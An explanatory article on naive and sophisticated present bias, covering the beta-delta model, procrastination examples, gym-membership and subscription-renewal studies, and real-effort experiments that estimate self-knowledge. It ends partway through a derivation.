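# Naivete and Sophistication About One's Own Present Bias

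## What does it mean to be naive about one's own present bias?

Present bias is the tendency to give costs and rewards more weight when they are immediate than when the whole trade-off lies in the future. Someone with a present bias may decide on Friday to start a diet on Monday, then on Monday prefer to start on Tuesday. Economists call her sophisticated if she foresees this on Friday, and naive if she expects to carry out the plan. The terms describe what people believe about their future behavior, so a naive person and a sophisticated one can be equally present-biased. A naive dieter may know that she is giving in to impatience today, but she wrongly expects not to do so later.

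### Why plans come undone

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1956) imagined a person who makes the best possible plan for using a fixed stock of goods over the coming years and is free to reconsider it at any time. He concluded that she generally will not keep to the plan, even if her tastes and means turn out exactly as she expected.

The reason is how she discounts the future, meaning how much less she cares about a pleasure because it has not arrived yet. Strotz distinguished two things that can affect how much weight a person gives a future pleasure. She may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is her birthday, and that reason depends on the calendar date, so it stays the same as the date approaches. Or she may care little about the champagne now only because September is months away. In that case the weight she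 gives it changes as September gets closer, and the plan that looks best to her may change too.

Strotz showed that people who discount future years by their distance will plan consistently only if they discount at a constant rate. If a person discounts each further year by the same proportion, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same whether she judges it in 1956 or in 1957. Any other pattern leads to time inconsistency, which means making a plan and later preferring to depart from it although nothing relevant has changed except the date. Strotz supposed that most people begin life overvaluing near satisfactions and learn to plan consistently, so far as they do, from parents and social pressure.

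Strotz saw that much depends on whether a person recognises that she will later want to abandon today's plan. He called someone who does not recognise this a spendthrift. Someone who does can "precommit" by closing off later options so that she has to follow the plan. Strotz, for example, chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used. Someone who recognises the problem but cannot precommit can plan consistently by ruling out every plan she knows she would later disobey and choosing the best of the rest. In later vocabulary, the spendthrift is naive, and the person who precommits or plans consistently is sophisticated.

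### The β-δ model

The standard formula for present bias came from a different problem. Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, used it to describe how a generation weighs its own welfare against that of its descendants. In the 1990s David Laibson applied it to a single person at different dates, notably in a study of consumers who can lock their savings away, *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997). The formula is

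Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

Here t is the present period, which may be a day or a week. uₜ is how good or bad the person feels in that period, and uₜ₊₁, uₜ₊₂ and so on are how she will feel in later periods. Uₜ is the total she tries to maximize when she chooses in period t. The factor δ (delta), between 0 and 1, represents ordinary impatience. Each further period of delay shrinks a pleasure or pain by the same proportion, which is Strotz's constant rate. The factor β (beta), also between 0 and 1, shrinks every future pleasure or pain once, however far off it is. With β = 1 there is no present bias, and the lower β is, the stronger the bias.

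*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives an example of how β can reverse a plan. A person must do either seven hours of an unpleasant job on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. Suppose β = 0.5 and δ = 1. On 1 February, she halves both, compares 3.5 with 4, and chooses the seven hours. On 1 April, she halves only the eight hours, compares 7 with 4, and puts the job off. β doesn't affect her choice between two future dates because it multiplies both sides, but it does once one of the dates is today. δ cannot cause this reversal because, whatever its value, it discounts the later date relative to the earlier one by the same proportion whenever she chooses.

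A low δ alone is a poor explanation for short-term impatience. *Present Bias*, a short review of the field by O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), illustrates this with a calculation. Suppose a man has no present bias and cares 1 percent more about his well-being today than tomorrow. Compounded over a year, 0.99 to the power 365 is about 0.026, so he would have to care roughly forty times as much about today as about the same day next year, which nobody does. A β slightly below 1 can explain the impatience from one day to the next without implying such heavy discounting over the long run.

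The model's sharp line between now and later is a simplification that not everyone accepts. Psychologists have mostly used a smooth hyperbolic curve, in which value falls with delay x as 1/(1 + kx), steeply at first and then more gently. O'Donoghue and Rabin think the sharp line is closer to the psychology, though they concede that there is little direct evidence comparing the two. George Ainslie, who began studying impulse control in pigeons in the 1970s, disagrees. In *"Eyes Open" Self-Control* he argues that people sometimes resist a temptation while paying full attention to it, because of their current prospects alone. He says the pure hyperbolic curve predicts this, but the β-δ form has difficulty doing so. His objection concerns willpower more than foresight, and it does not affect the definitions of naive and sophisticated.

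### What a person believes about her later self

The formula describes what a person wants at each moment, but not what she expects to want next week. That expectation affects what she does now, because she cannot simply dictate next week's choice. Economists write it as β̂ (beta-hat), the value of β that a person believes her future self will have. A sophisticated person has β̂ = β. A naive person has β̂ = 1, meaning she is present-biased now but expects no present bias later. A partially naive person has a β̂ between β and 1, so she expects some present bias, but less than she will have.

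O'Donoghue and Rabin's 1999 paper deals almost entirely with full naivete and full sophistication. They added partial naivete in *Choice and Procrastination* (2000), which appeared as a journal article in 2001. Their analysis makes some simplifying assumptions that are easy to overlook. The person is certain of her β̂, though a real person might consider a range of values possible. She also thinks her later selves will share her present view, so she is, in their phrase, completely naive about her naivete. Finally, she does not fully learn the extent of her present bias from experience, or she learns it in general but keeps underestimating it in each particular case. O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge that their analysis depends on this last assumption.

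### One report, four Saturdays

The example that made the distinction well known comes from the 1999 paper. A person has four weeks to write a report for work. Writing it takes a Saturday, and on Saturdays she goes to the cinema. The cinema is showing a mediocre film this Saturday, a good one the next, a great one the third, and a Johnny Depp film, the best of all, on the last. The pleasure she would give up by missing each film is 3, 5, 8 and 13, respectively. The report brings the same later reward whenever she writes it, so the reward cancels out of every comparison. Each Saturday she can decide only whether to write the report that day. She cannot commit herself to a later Saturday, and she must write it on the fourth if she hasn't already.

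Let β = 0.5 and δ = 1. The value 0.5 keeps the arithmetic easy and is not an estimate of anyone's bias. The table gives the cost of writing the report as she feels it on each Saturday, which is the full cost if she writes it that day and half the cost if she leaves it for later.

| Judging on | Do it today | Leave it to Saturday 2 | Leave it to Saturday 3 | Leave it to Saturday 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
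| Saturday 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Saturday 2 | 5 | | 4 | 6.5 |
| Saturday 3 | 8 | | | 6.5 |
| Saturday 4 | 13 | | | |

A time-consistent person, with β = 1, doesn't halve the later numbers. She compares 3, 5, 8 and 13 and writes the report on the first Saturday.

The naive person sees that 2.5 is the smallest number in the top row and goes to the cinema, sincerely intending to write the report next week. Next week the smallest number is 4, so she goes again and intends to write it on the third Saturday. On the third Saturday she puts it off again, because 6.5 is less than 8. She misses the Depp film on the last Saturday, a loss of 13, more than four times the loss of 3 she would have had by writing the report on the first. She never planned this. If she had been made to choose on the first Saturday between writing the report that day and writing it on the last, she would have written it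 that day, because 3 is less than 6.5.

The sophisticated person works backward through the same table. She predicts that she would put the report off on the third Saturday, because 6.5 is less than 8. On the second Saturday, she would therefore be choosing between writing it then and writing it on the fourth, and she would write it then, because 5 is less than 6.5. Knowing this, she goes to the cinema on the first Saturday, because 2.5 is less than 3. She writes the report on the second Saturday, one week later than the time-consistent person because she is still biased, but two weeks earlier than the naive one because she foresees her bias.

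### How much naivete is enough?

The same reasoning covers someone who is partially naive, who uses β̂ to predict what her later selves will do and then uses her true β to choose today. Todd Sarver (2024) works through the four Saturdays in his lecture slides, *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*. The partially naive person expects to write the report on the third Saturday if 8 is no more than 13 times β̂, that is, if β̂ is at least 8/13 (about 0.615). In that case, she expects to write it on the second Saturday if 5 is no more than 8 times β̂, that is, if β̂ is at least 5/8 (0.625).

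| Her β̂ (true β = 0.5) | What she expects on Saturday 1 if she waits | When she writes the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 up to about 0.615 | To write it on Saturday 2 | Saturday 2 |
| About 0.615 up to 0.625 | To write it on Saturday 3 | Saturday 1 |
| 0.625 up to 1 | To write it on Saturday 2 | Saturday 4 |

Anyone with a β̂ of 0.625 or more does exactly what the fully naive person does and puts the report off until the last Saturday. She may know that she will be weak, and may even have a fair idea how weak. She would do the report earlier if she foresaw that she would put it off on the third Saturday, but her estimate of her own self-control is slightly too optimistic for her to see this.

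In the narrow middle band, the person expects that if she skips this week she will skip next week too, so she acts at once, as a time-consistent person would. Her belief is less accurate than the sophisticated person's, but she does better. So having more accurate beliefs about oneself does not always lead to a better result, even in an example with four dates and one task.

O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Choice and Procrastination* shows that for any given situation there is a minimum degree of naivete below which severe procrastination does not occur, but that for any degree of naivete, however slight, some situations produce it. Suppose a job must be done by the tenth week, and its cost starts at 3 and rises by 80 percent a week. To a person whose present bias is β = 0.5 but who believes it is β̂ = 0.6, doing the job a week later feels 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 times as costly as doing it now, so she waits.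 She believes that next week a further delay will feel 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08 times as costly as acting, so she expects to act then. She puts the job off for nine weeks and does it in the tenth, when the deadline forces her to, at a cost of about 595. A sophisticated person with the same bias does it in the second week, at a cost of 5.4. The naive person procrastinates this way whenever costs grow each period by a factor between 1/β̂ and 1/β, a range that exists however slightly β̂ exceeds β.

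Each delay does a naive person little harm, but she can delay too many times, each time believing it will be the last. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) put limits on the resulting losses. They judge outcomes by "long-run utility", which is what the person would want if she looked at all the dates from outside, with no date counting as now. Let X be the largest cost or reward that can arise. When costs are immediate, a sophisticated person loses at most X(1 − β)/β compared with a time-consistent one, which is a ninth of X at β = 0.9. A naive person can lose nearly 2X, the whole reward plus the largest cost, at any β below 1.

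The sophisticated person's behaviour also seems partly artificial. If costs rise by half each week and β is again 0.5, she acts in the first week when the number of weeks is odd and in the second when it is even, a pattern Sarver finds strange. He attributes it partly to the simple set-up, which has a fixed deadline and no uncertainty, and points to later work that adds uncertainty and finds a more natural rule, under which the person acts whenever the cost falls below a certain level. The lesson about naive delay depends less on this set-up than the prediction of exactly when a sophisticated person acts.

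### When foresight makes things worse

In a variation on this example, the person has a coupon for a single film, to use on any of the same four Saturdays, and cannot afford to pay for another. The films are still worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her, as in the first table, but these are now pleasures she gets at once, so she wants the largest one.

The time-consistent person waits for the Depp film and gets 13. The naive person also plans to wait for it. Her present bias halves its value to 6.5 while it is still in the future, but that is more than the 3 and 5 she could get on the first two Saturdays. On the third Saturday, the great film is worth 8 to her today, so she uses the coupon and gets 8.

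The sophisticated person knows she will give in on the third Saturday. On the second Saturday she would therefore be choosing between 5 now and half of 8, and she would take the 5. Knowing this, she chooses today between 3 now and half of 5, so she uses the coupon on the mediocre film and gets 3. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this unwinding to the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who know that cooperation will fail in the last round have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Her reasoning is sound, but it leaves her worse off judged from any of the four Saturdays, including the first, when she would have preferred the Depp film at 6.5.

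Partial naivete helps in this case. A person whose β̂ is above 8/13 believes she will hold out on the third Saturday, so she waits through the first two and gets 8. If her β̂ is 8/13 or lower, she expects to give in and takes 3.

In O'Donoghue and Rabin's account, awareness of one's present bias helps when expecting to misbehave later makes misbehaving now seem worse, and hurts when it makes misbehaving now seem less bad. A smoker who keeps meaning to quit tomorrow would be better off knowing that she will say the same tomorrow. Someone who has never smoked but is sure she will start eventually may decide she might as well start now. O'Donoghue and Rabin think awareness helps more often than it hurts in real life, including in addiction, but they have not proved it. The model alone therefore does not settle whether people should plan around their own lapses.

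Even the contrast between costs and rewards holds reliably only for something done once. In another of their examples, three films are worth 6, 11 and 21, again with β = 0.5. With one ticket, the sophisticated person sees the first film and the naive person sees the second. With two tickets each, the naive person sees the first two films, while the sophisticated person skips the first because doing so forces her to save a ticket for the last.

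### Commitment devices and projection bias

The sophisticated filmgoer would like somebody to hold her coupon until the fourth Saturday. That would be a commitment device, an arrangement a person takes up to restrict or penalise her own later choices so that she keeps to a plan. The naive filmgoer does not want one, because she already expects to wait. Economists therefore often treat demand for commitment as a sign of sophistication. Laibson's leading example is the illiquid asset, such as a house or a savings bond. He likened it to the goose that laid golden eggs, because it pays its owner steadily but is hard to sell on an impulse.

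Demand for a commitment device is not a reliable sign of sophistication, because sophisticated people don't always want one and people also accept restrictions for other reasons. In the report example, the sophisticated person wants no device because she will write the report on the second Saturday, which is the day she would choose on the first. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out in their 2015 review that illiquid assets pay a premium, so a naive saver who does not expect to need the money may buy them too. A person who keeps buying snacks in small, expensive packs may be rationing herself, or she may predict each time that she will not want many.

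Freeman, an economist at Simon Fraser University, found a way to tell the types apart without a commitment device, by adding an extra chance to do the task that the person then does not use. In the report example, if the naive person cannot write the report on the second Saturday, she compares 3 for the first Saturday with 4 and 6.5 for the third and fourth, and writes it on the first. If the second Saturday is also available, she does not use it but delays until the fourth. An unused chance can instead make a sophisticated person act earlier, because she fears she would use it if she waited.

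People can also misjudge what they will enjoy. Projection bias is expecting one's future tastes to resemble one's present tastes more than they will, as when someone shops for the week straight after a large lunch and buys too little. The snack buyer may be making this mistake if she forgets what hunger is like. Projection bias would make her wrong about how much she will later like the snacks, whereas a naive person can predict that correctly and still misjudge how heavily she will weigh the pleasure of eating them right away against the cost afterwards. Both errors lead to the same broken plan, so they are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone.

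### Pleasures and pains, not dates of payment

In every example above, the numbers stand for something the person feels, such as boredom, effort, enjoyment of a good film or disappointment at missing one. β applies to the date of the feeling, not the date when money changes hands. O'Donoghue and Rabin make this the first lesson of their 2015 review and stress it because newcomers to the subject sometimes forget it.

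Suppose someone can have 100 dollars today or 110 in a month. If she has savings or can borrow cheaply, she should take the 110 however impatient she is, and use savings or a loan for anything she wants to buy tonight. Her choice shows whether she understands the arithmetic and how short of cash she is, but it need not show anything about β. The same is true of payments, because when she buys something, she usually bears the price later, by going without something else, whatever day the shop takes the money.

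Present bias can delay the receipt of money. Sorting out a retirement account takes a tedious afternoon now and brings returns in old age, so a naive person puts off the work and delays the returns. Anyone who applied β directly to the payments would instead expect present bias to make people seek them sooner. Experimenters who want to measure present bias have therefore begun to ask people when they would like to do unpleasant work, instead of when they would like to be paid. O'Donoghue and Rabin cite a comparison of the two methods by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, which found present bias in choices about work but not in choices about money.

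## Why do people pay for gym memberships they hardly use?

A visit to the gym takes effort today and improves health later, so a present-biased person goes less often than she planned to. To choose how to pay, she also has to predict how often she will go, since a flat monthly fee is good value only for someone who goes often. If people are naive about their present bias, they should buy more access than they use. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, tested this prediction with the records of 7,752 people who joined three New England health clubs between 1997 and 2001. The records show which contract each member chose and which days she came.

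At the two more expensive clubs, a new member had three ways to pay. The monthly contract cost $70 to $85 a month and renewed automatically until she cancelled in person or by letter. The annual contract cost ten times the monthly fee, paid in advance, and ended after a year unless she signed up again. The third option was a ten-visit pass for $100. Of the members who chose one of the flat-fee contracts, 89 percent started with the monthly one.

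### What members paid and how often they went

Many employers subsidised their staff's memberships, so DellaVigna and Malmendier based their price calculations on the 866 monthly members who paid at least $70 a month themselves. In their first six months, these members paid about $75 a month and averaged 4.36 visits a month, which is more than $17 a visit. Eighty percent of them would have paid less for the same visits with ten-visit passes. Over a whole membership, the average member spent $1,423 and could have saved $614. Missing records probably don't explain these results, because an employee swiped each card while the member exercised, and the clubs had to report attendance to the employers who paid the subsidies.

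The clubs did not ask members how often they expected to come, so DellaVigna and Malmendier interviewed 48 gym users in a Californian shopping mall. On average they expected to go 9.5 times in the following month, while the members in the club records went 4.17 times a month. These were different people, so the comparison is only suggestive. But the flat fee would be the right choice for someone who did go nine or ten times a month, so such a forecast would explain the purchase. When asked to imagine that they expected to go five times a month, 30 of the 48 preferred the passes to a $70 monthly contract.

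Members also kept paying after they stopped going. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a monthly member's last visit and the end of her contract, and she paid $187 in fees over that time. For one in five, the gap was four months or more.

Both contracts charge a flat fee, but monthly members pay more per month than annual members in exchange for the freedom to leave at any time. Surprisingly, monthly members were 17 percent more likely to still be enrolled after 14 months.

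| | Monthly contract | Annual contract |
|---|---|---|
| Price per visit at the start | $17.27 (first six months) | $15.22 (first year) |
| Average loss compared with ten-visit passes | $614 | None |
| Still enrolled after 14 months | About 47% | About 40% |
| Visits per month at the start | 4.36 | 4.36 |
| Visits per month later, among those who stayed | 3.63 (months 7 to 12) | 5.98 (second year) |

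The enrolment figures include subsidised members and allow for differences in age, sex and similar characteristics. The other rows cover only members who paid the full fee, and the second-year figure for annual members is based on just 35 people. Among all members, those on annual contracts were keener from the start, making about 10 percent more visits than monthly members in months two to four. Annual contracts expired automatically after a year, and members who rarely went did not renew. Monthly members had to make an effort to leave, and many who rarely went stayed enrolled. By the 27th month, the difference in enrolment was too small to distinguish from chance.

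### One mistake, made twice

DellaVigna and Malmendier think overestimated self-control best explains the whole pattern. A naive person expects to weigh effort against health next month as patiently as she does when she signs up, so she forecasts too many visits and chooses the flat fee. She makes the same mistake about cancelling, which is a small nuisance now but saves money later. She puts it off, just as the naive person in the earlier example puts off the report.

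A simplified version of their calculation shows how much naive and sophisticated members can differ. Suppose a member would pay $15 to avoid the nuisance of cancelling. She goes about once a week, so she would save about $1 a day by switching to passes, and her β is 0.7. Cancelling today feels like a cost of $15. Cancelling tomorrow feels like 0.7 × ($15 + $1) = $11.20, so she waits. If she is naive, she expects to cancel tomorrow, but tomorrow she makes the same calculation and waits again. If she is sophisticated, she knows she will be tempted again, so she considers how long the delay could really last. A seven-day delay feels like 0.7 × ($15 + $7) = $15.40, which is worse than cancelling now, so she will cancel within about a week.

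In DellaVigna and Malmendier's own version, the nuisance of cancelling varies from day to day, so even a naive member eventually reaches a day when cancelling is easy enough. With a β of 0.7, she takes a little over 60 days on average and has about a one in five chance of taking more than 120, which fits the club records. A sophisticated member takes about 5 days with a β of 0.8 and fewer than 15 with a β of 0.5. The fit for naive members depends on how much the nuisance varies, because with much larger variation they too would soon cancel.

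This explanation also depends on members not knowing the cancellation deadline. A member who cancelled after the 10th of the month owed another month's fee, so even a naive member who knew the date would have had a strong reason to act on the 10th. *Overestimating Self-Control* (2004), an earlier version of the paper, reports a survey of people in the mall. Of the 20 whose clubs had such a deadline, only one knew when it was.

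### Other explanations

A member who is unsure how much she will exercise might reasonably pay more for a monthly contract than an annual one because she can leave it sooner. But a pass gives her even more freedom, and someone who pays for the right to leave should be quick to use it. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated that a time-consistent person would wait at most ten days for a convenient day to cancel. A sophisticated present-biased person has a better reason to buy the flat fee, since it makes each visit free and so encourages her to go, but she would still cancel within days once she no longer wanted the membership.

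Sales pressure is harder to rule out. Staff have a reason to steer people towards flat fees, because clubs earn more from them than from passes. One health insurer openly offered its members either 20 percent off the flat fee or single visits at $6. The 1,566 who took the monthly contract paid $10.31 a visit in their first six months, so ignorance of the cheaper option was not the reason, but staff could still have talked them into it. DellaVigna and Malmendier accept that persuasion can account for most of their findings, although it does not explain why people in a shopping mall forecast 9.5 visits.

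Forgetting might explain why people cancel late, but it does not explain why they overpay in the months when they are still going. DellaVigna and Malmendier add that people who know they are forgetful should avoid contracts that renew automatically, yet most members chose one. The records weaken this argument because they cover only people who joined, and so leave out anyone who stayed away for fear of forgetting to cancel.

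Club records cannot rule out overestimated efficiency as an explanation. A person may expect to be better organised next month, with more free time and fewer interruptions, without expecting to be any more patient. She would then overestimate how often she will go and how promptly she will cancel, as a naive person does. DellaVigna and Malmendier name both naivete and overestimated efficiency as leading explanations. They find that members who paid the most per visit tended to cancel latest, as one would expect if a single trait caused both mistakes. But the correlation is only about 0.19, and either trait could produce it.

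### Selling to people who overestimate themselves

In *Contract Design and Self Control* (2004), DellaVigna and Malmendier worked out the most profitable contract for a firm whose customers are present-biased and at least partly naive. If the firm sells something like exercise, which takes effort now and brings benefits later, it should charge less per visit than the visit costs to provide and make its money from the flat fee.

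Suppose a club cuts its price per visit by $1. A customer who expects to come 9.5 times a month, as in the attendance figures above, values the cut at $9.50 a month, so she will accept a flat fee that much higher. But she comes only about 4.2 times, so the cut costs the club about $4.20. The club gains about $5.30 a month from her mistaken forecast, and it can keep cutting the price and raising the fee as long as the extra visits that the lower price attracts don't cost it too much. A sophisticated customer also likes a low price per visit, because it makes her more likely to go. But she knows roughly how often she will go, so she will not accept a higher fee for visits she doesn't expect to make.

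Automatic renewal is profitable for a similar reason. A naive customer gives little thought to the terms after the first few months, since she expects to cancel as soon as the membership stops being worth the money. The firm can therefore attract her with good terms at the start, charge more later and make it slightly troublesome to cancel. For things with immediate benefits and delayed costs, such as shopping on a credit card, the most profitable price for use is above the firm's cost, not below it as with gyms. A customer who expects to borrow little does not mind a high charge for borrowing. DellaVigna and Malmendier conclude that present bias leaves consumers worse off in these markets only if they are naive.

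Real gym contracts look much like this. DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed 97 clubs in the Boston area and found that 87 sold a monthly contract that renewed automatically, with no charge per visit. The free visits are weak evidence for the theory, though, because an extra visit costs a club very little, so even a club with perfectly rational customers might not charge for visits. Automatic renewal that takes some effort to cancel is stronger evidence.

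### Forecasts and attendance from the same people

Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, compared people's forecasts of how often they would go to the gym with how often they later went. They recruited 120 students and staff at Berkeley who did not regularly go to a gym, and had usable data for 111. Half of the recruits could earn $100 by going twice a week for four weeks. Before and after that month, Acland and Levy asked everyone how often they would go in five particular weeks of the autumn.

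To give participants a financial stake in their forecasts, Acland and Levy also offered coupons that paid between $1 and $7 for each day a person went to the gym in one of those weeks. Participants chose between a coupon and various fixed sums, both payable at the end of that week, so impatience should not have affected the choice. Someone who thinks a $2 coupon is worth $6 presumably expects to go about three times. Acland and Levy also asked for a direct forecast, and the two methods gave similar answers.

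Participants overestimated how often they would go to the gym. They forecast 2.5 to 5.5 times their actual attendance before the incentive month, and still two to four times their actual attendance after it. They overestimated at every coupon value and for weeks without a coupon.

Acland and Levy also used the coupons to look for awareness of self-control problems. A sophisticated person who wants to exercise more should value a coupon above the money she expects to earn from it, because the coupon will push her to go. On average, participants valued the coupons at less than their own forecasts implied, and differences in attitude to risk did not explain the gap. Acland and Levy take this as further evidence of naivete, and think it may help explain why few people take up commitment contracts, in which a person stakes money on her own attendance. The published article does not estimate β̂,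 but an earlier working version did. That estimate implied that someone with a β of 0.7 expects a β of about 0.9, but only under assumptions that Acland and Levy call strong.

Some of the error had nothing to do with self-control. Between the first and second round of questions, forecasts fell by about 0.7 visits a week. Forecasts made five weeks ahead fell by about as much, so the drop did not happen because the weeks in question had come closer. Acland and Levy suggest that students start out too optimistic about their free time and become more realistic once the term is under way. This is the overestimated efficiency described in the previous study. It seems to explain a fair share of the first round's error, but it cannot easily explain all of it, since forecasts were still far too high a month into the term.

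Participants also made a mistake in the opposite direction. Over the next two months, people who had been offered the $100, whether or not they earned it, went to the gym 0.188 more times a week than the others, though most of this gain disappeared after the winter break. They had not foreseen the gain. After the paid month, their forecasts for weeks without coupons rose by 0.42 visits a week relative to everyone else's, about as much as one would expect if they had only just discovered their new habit. Acland and Levy interpret this as projection bias, because before the month participants had expected their future taste for exercise to resemble their present one. But the pattern appeared only for weeks without coupons, and participants may also have learned that they liked the gym or made friends there.

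People who have just joined a gym on their own are more like DellaVigna and Malmendier's members than are people whom researchers recruited because they rarely exercise. Of the 836 people who joined a gym in a large Midwestern city over eight months, 690 took part in a trial by Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2017), reported in *Can Financial Incentives Help People Trying to Establish New Habits?* In a short survey at enrollment, they forecast an average of three visits a week. Members who received no incentive went twice in their first week and about once a week by the end of the second month. More than half of the participants said in the survey that they had never kept up an exercise routine for long, so a lack of past failures cannot explain the forecast, though people may misremember how often they used to go.

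Three randomly chosen groups could earn a reward for going to the gym at least nine times in their first six weeks. The reward was a $30 gift card for one group, a $60 gift card for another, and an item worth about $30 that members chose in advance for the third. A fourth group received $30 however often they went. Judging from the ranges they ticked on the survey, people in this group put their chance of making nine visits at about 78 percent, but 48 percent did so. The offers raised that share by nine or ten percentage points, but they added only about 0.14 visits a week on average and had no detectable effect after the six weeks.

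Members who could earn a reward were no more confident of reaching nine visits than those who could not. Carrera and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason the incentives did so little. Someone who is already sure she will go nine times expects to earn the money without changing anything. If so, overconfidence both leads people to buy the wrong contract and weakens the incentives that might have helped them use it.

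### Naivete or inertia?

The gym trials are good evidence that people overestimate how often they will exercise, but they do little to explain why members take so long to cancel. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) provides more direct evidence from other kinds of subscription. It uses records from a large American payment card network to follow subscribers to ten services, including entertainment, security and newspapers. When a bank replaces a card, the subscription usually ends unless the subscriber enters the new details. The share of subscribers remaining fell by about eight percentage points a month around a card replacement, compared with two in other months. Many people had evidently been paying for something they did not want enough to renew.

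Einav and colleagues estimated two models of why people are slow to cancel subscriptions. In the first, subscribers think about the subscription in only 18 percent of months on average. In the second, they always think about it but find cancelling a nuisance. Compared with prompt cancellation, inertia raises a firm's revenue by an average of 87 percent in the first model and 120 percent in the second, though the effect ranges from 14 percent to over 200 percent between services. Einav and colleagues could not tell from the card records which model is right, but they suspect that inattention matters more. The records also don't show what people expected when they signed up, so a subscriber who foresaw her inertia and accepted it as part of the price would look the same in the records as one who did not.

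In *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026) observed people before they subscribed. They randomised the trial offers that 1.4 million readers saw at the paywall of a large European newspaper. The trials lasted two or four weeks and cost nothing or €0.99. Some became paid subscriptions unless the reader cancelled, and others ended automatically. When the offer renewed automatically, 35 percent fewer readers took out any subscription during the promotion. The renewal terms should have made little difference if readers had believed they would cancel in time or had given no thought to it.

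Those who did accept such an offer behaved much like DellaVigna and Malmendier's monthly members. They were slow to cancel after the trial and hardly used the newspaper's website. Miller and colleagues estimate that an inert reader who wants to cancel has a more than 80 percent chance of failing to do so in any given month. They also estimate that 35 to 55 percent of readers are not inert at all, and that 83 to 92 percent of the inert ones know they are inert. On these figures, naive readers make up only about 4 to 11 percent of all readers. Their share was up to five times higher among those who accepted the renewing offer, because many readers who knew they were inert had turned it down.

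DellaVigna and Malmendier's data cover only people who joined a gym, so they may contain an unusually high share of naive people and overstate how common naivete is among everyone who considered joining. The data also do not show that the naive members were mistaken about their patience in particular. Miller and colleagues find more support for inattention than for other sources of inertia, and a person can know that she tends to forget subscriptions without knowing how much she will procrastinate over exercise.

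The estimate of 83 to 92 percent also has weaknesses. The model treats readers as either fully aware or fully unaware of their inertia, because the data could not separate the intermediate cases. Some readers may also have refused the renewing offer because they resented the company for making it. The model includes a term for this resentment, but its split between resentment and foresight depends on how well it describes readers' choices. The fall in take-up comes directly from the randomised offers and does not depend on the model.

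The newspaper results also complicate the theory that automatic renewal is profitable. Over 20 months, the renewing offers left the newspaper with 23 percent fewer subscribers in total, and readers who had seen them were less likely to subscribe even long after the promotion ended. Miller and colleagues also simulated which readers the newspaper should show renewing offers to in order to maximize revenue or subscribers. A reader's predicted naivete was only a weak guide to whether she should get one, which suggests the newspaper had little to gain from choosing contracts on that basis. They think a firm whose customers are mostly aware of their inertia might gain both subscribers and revenue by promising reminders and easy cancellation.

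## How naive are people when they predict their own work?

The gym studies don't show how much of people's optimism comes from present bias and how much from expecting too much free time. To get closer to an answer, economists have run experiments in which they control the work, the pay and the dates. They pay people to do dull computer tasks, ask each person in advance how much she wants to do on a later date, and ask again when the date arrives. Some experiments also ask her beforehand to predict her second answer. The drop from the first answer to the second gives an estimate of β, and the prediction gives an estimate of β̂.

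### Present bias for work, hardly any for money

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) recruited 102 people at Berkeley for a seven-week experiment. *Working Over Time* is the working paper that reports it, and the final version appeared in 2015. Participants had two jobs, copying rows of blurry Greek letters by clicking on an on-screen keyboard and clearing rows in the game Tetris. Each task took a little under a minute. In the first week, participants divided tasks between the second and third weeks. In the second week, with part of the work now due that day, they divided them again without seeing their earlier answers. Any answer could matter, because the computer then picked one of each participant's answers at random and she had to follow it. Everyone who finished the experiment received the same $100 in the seventh week, so participants were only deciding when to work.

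The main analysis covers 80 people. When they chose a week ahead, they assigned an average of 26.59 tasks to the earlier week. When that week came, they assigned it 24.12, about 9 percent fewer, which implies a β of 0.89. The same people also divided $20 between cash payments on different dates. These choices gave a β of 0.97 or 0.99, depending on which delays Augenblick and colleagues included, and the published article reports 0.99. This fits O'Donoghue and Rabin's lesson that β applies to when people feel something, not when they are paid. Over work, 56 percent of participants were present-biased, and 29 percent were biased the other way, choosing to do more when the work was immediate. A person's bias over work was almost uncorrelated with her bias over money (−0.05).

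Augenblick and colleagues offered participants a commitment device instead of asking them for predictions. In the first round, the computer had picked the later answers nine times out of ten. In the fourth week, participants could ask it to favour their advance answers instead. A fully naive person would not have cared which answers the computer favoured, but 59 percent chose this option when it was free. These people had also changed their minds more in the first round, cutting the current day's work by 3.58 tasks on average, compared with 0.89 for everyone else.

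Almost no participants would pay more than $0.25 for the device. This may be weak evidence of how well they knew themselves, since 3.58 tasks take about three minutes.

### How a prediction becomes an estimate of β̂

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, had 100 participants choose, over seven weeks, how many transcription tasks they would do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. Participants also predicted how many tasks they would choose when a later date arrived.

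Suppose the experimenters ask a woman on 1 March how many tasks she will do on 8 March at 40 cents each, and she says 40. They also ask her to predict her answer if they repeat the question on 8 March. When they do repeat it that day, she has to start work at once. The pay comes later, whatever she decides.

On 1 March, the work and the pay are both in the future. β shrinks both, so it has no effect on her answer. She adds tasks until one more would cost her as much effort as 40 cents is worth to her. On 8 March, the effort is immediate and only the pay is still in the future. If her β is 0.8, the 40 cents now feels like 32, so she chooses the number of tasks she would have chosen in advance for 32 cents. Write w for the wage, and c′(e) for the effort cost of the last task when she does e of them. With δ = 1, the three answers satisfy

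in advance: c′(e) = w

on the day: c′(e) = βw

predicted for the day: c′(e) = β̂w

If she does one task for each cent of the wage, she will choose 32 tasks on the day. If she predicts 32, β̂ = 0.8 and she is sophisticated. If she predicts 40, β̂ = 1 and she is naive, while a prediction of 36 means β̂ = 0.9.

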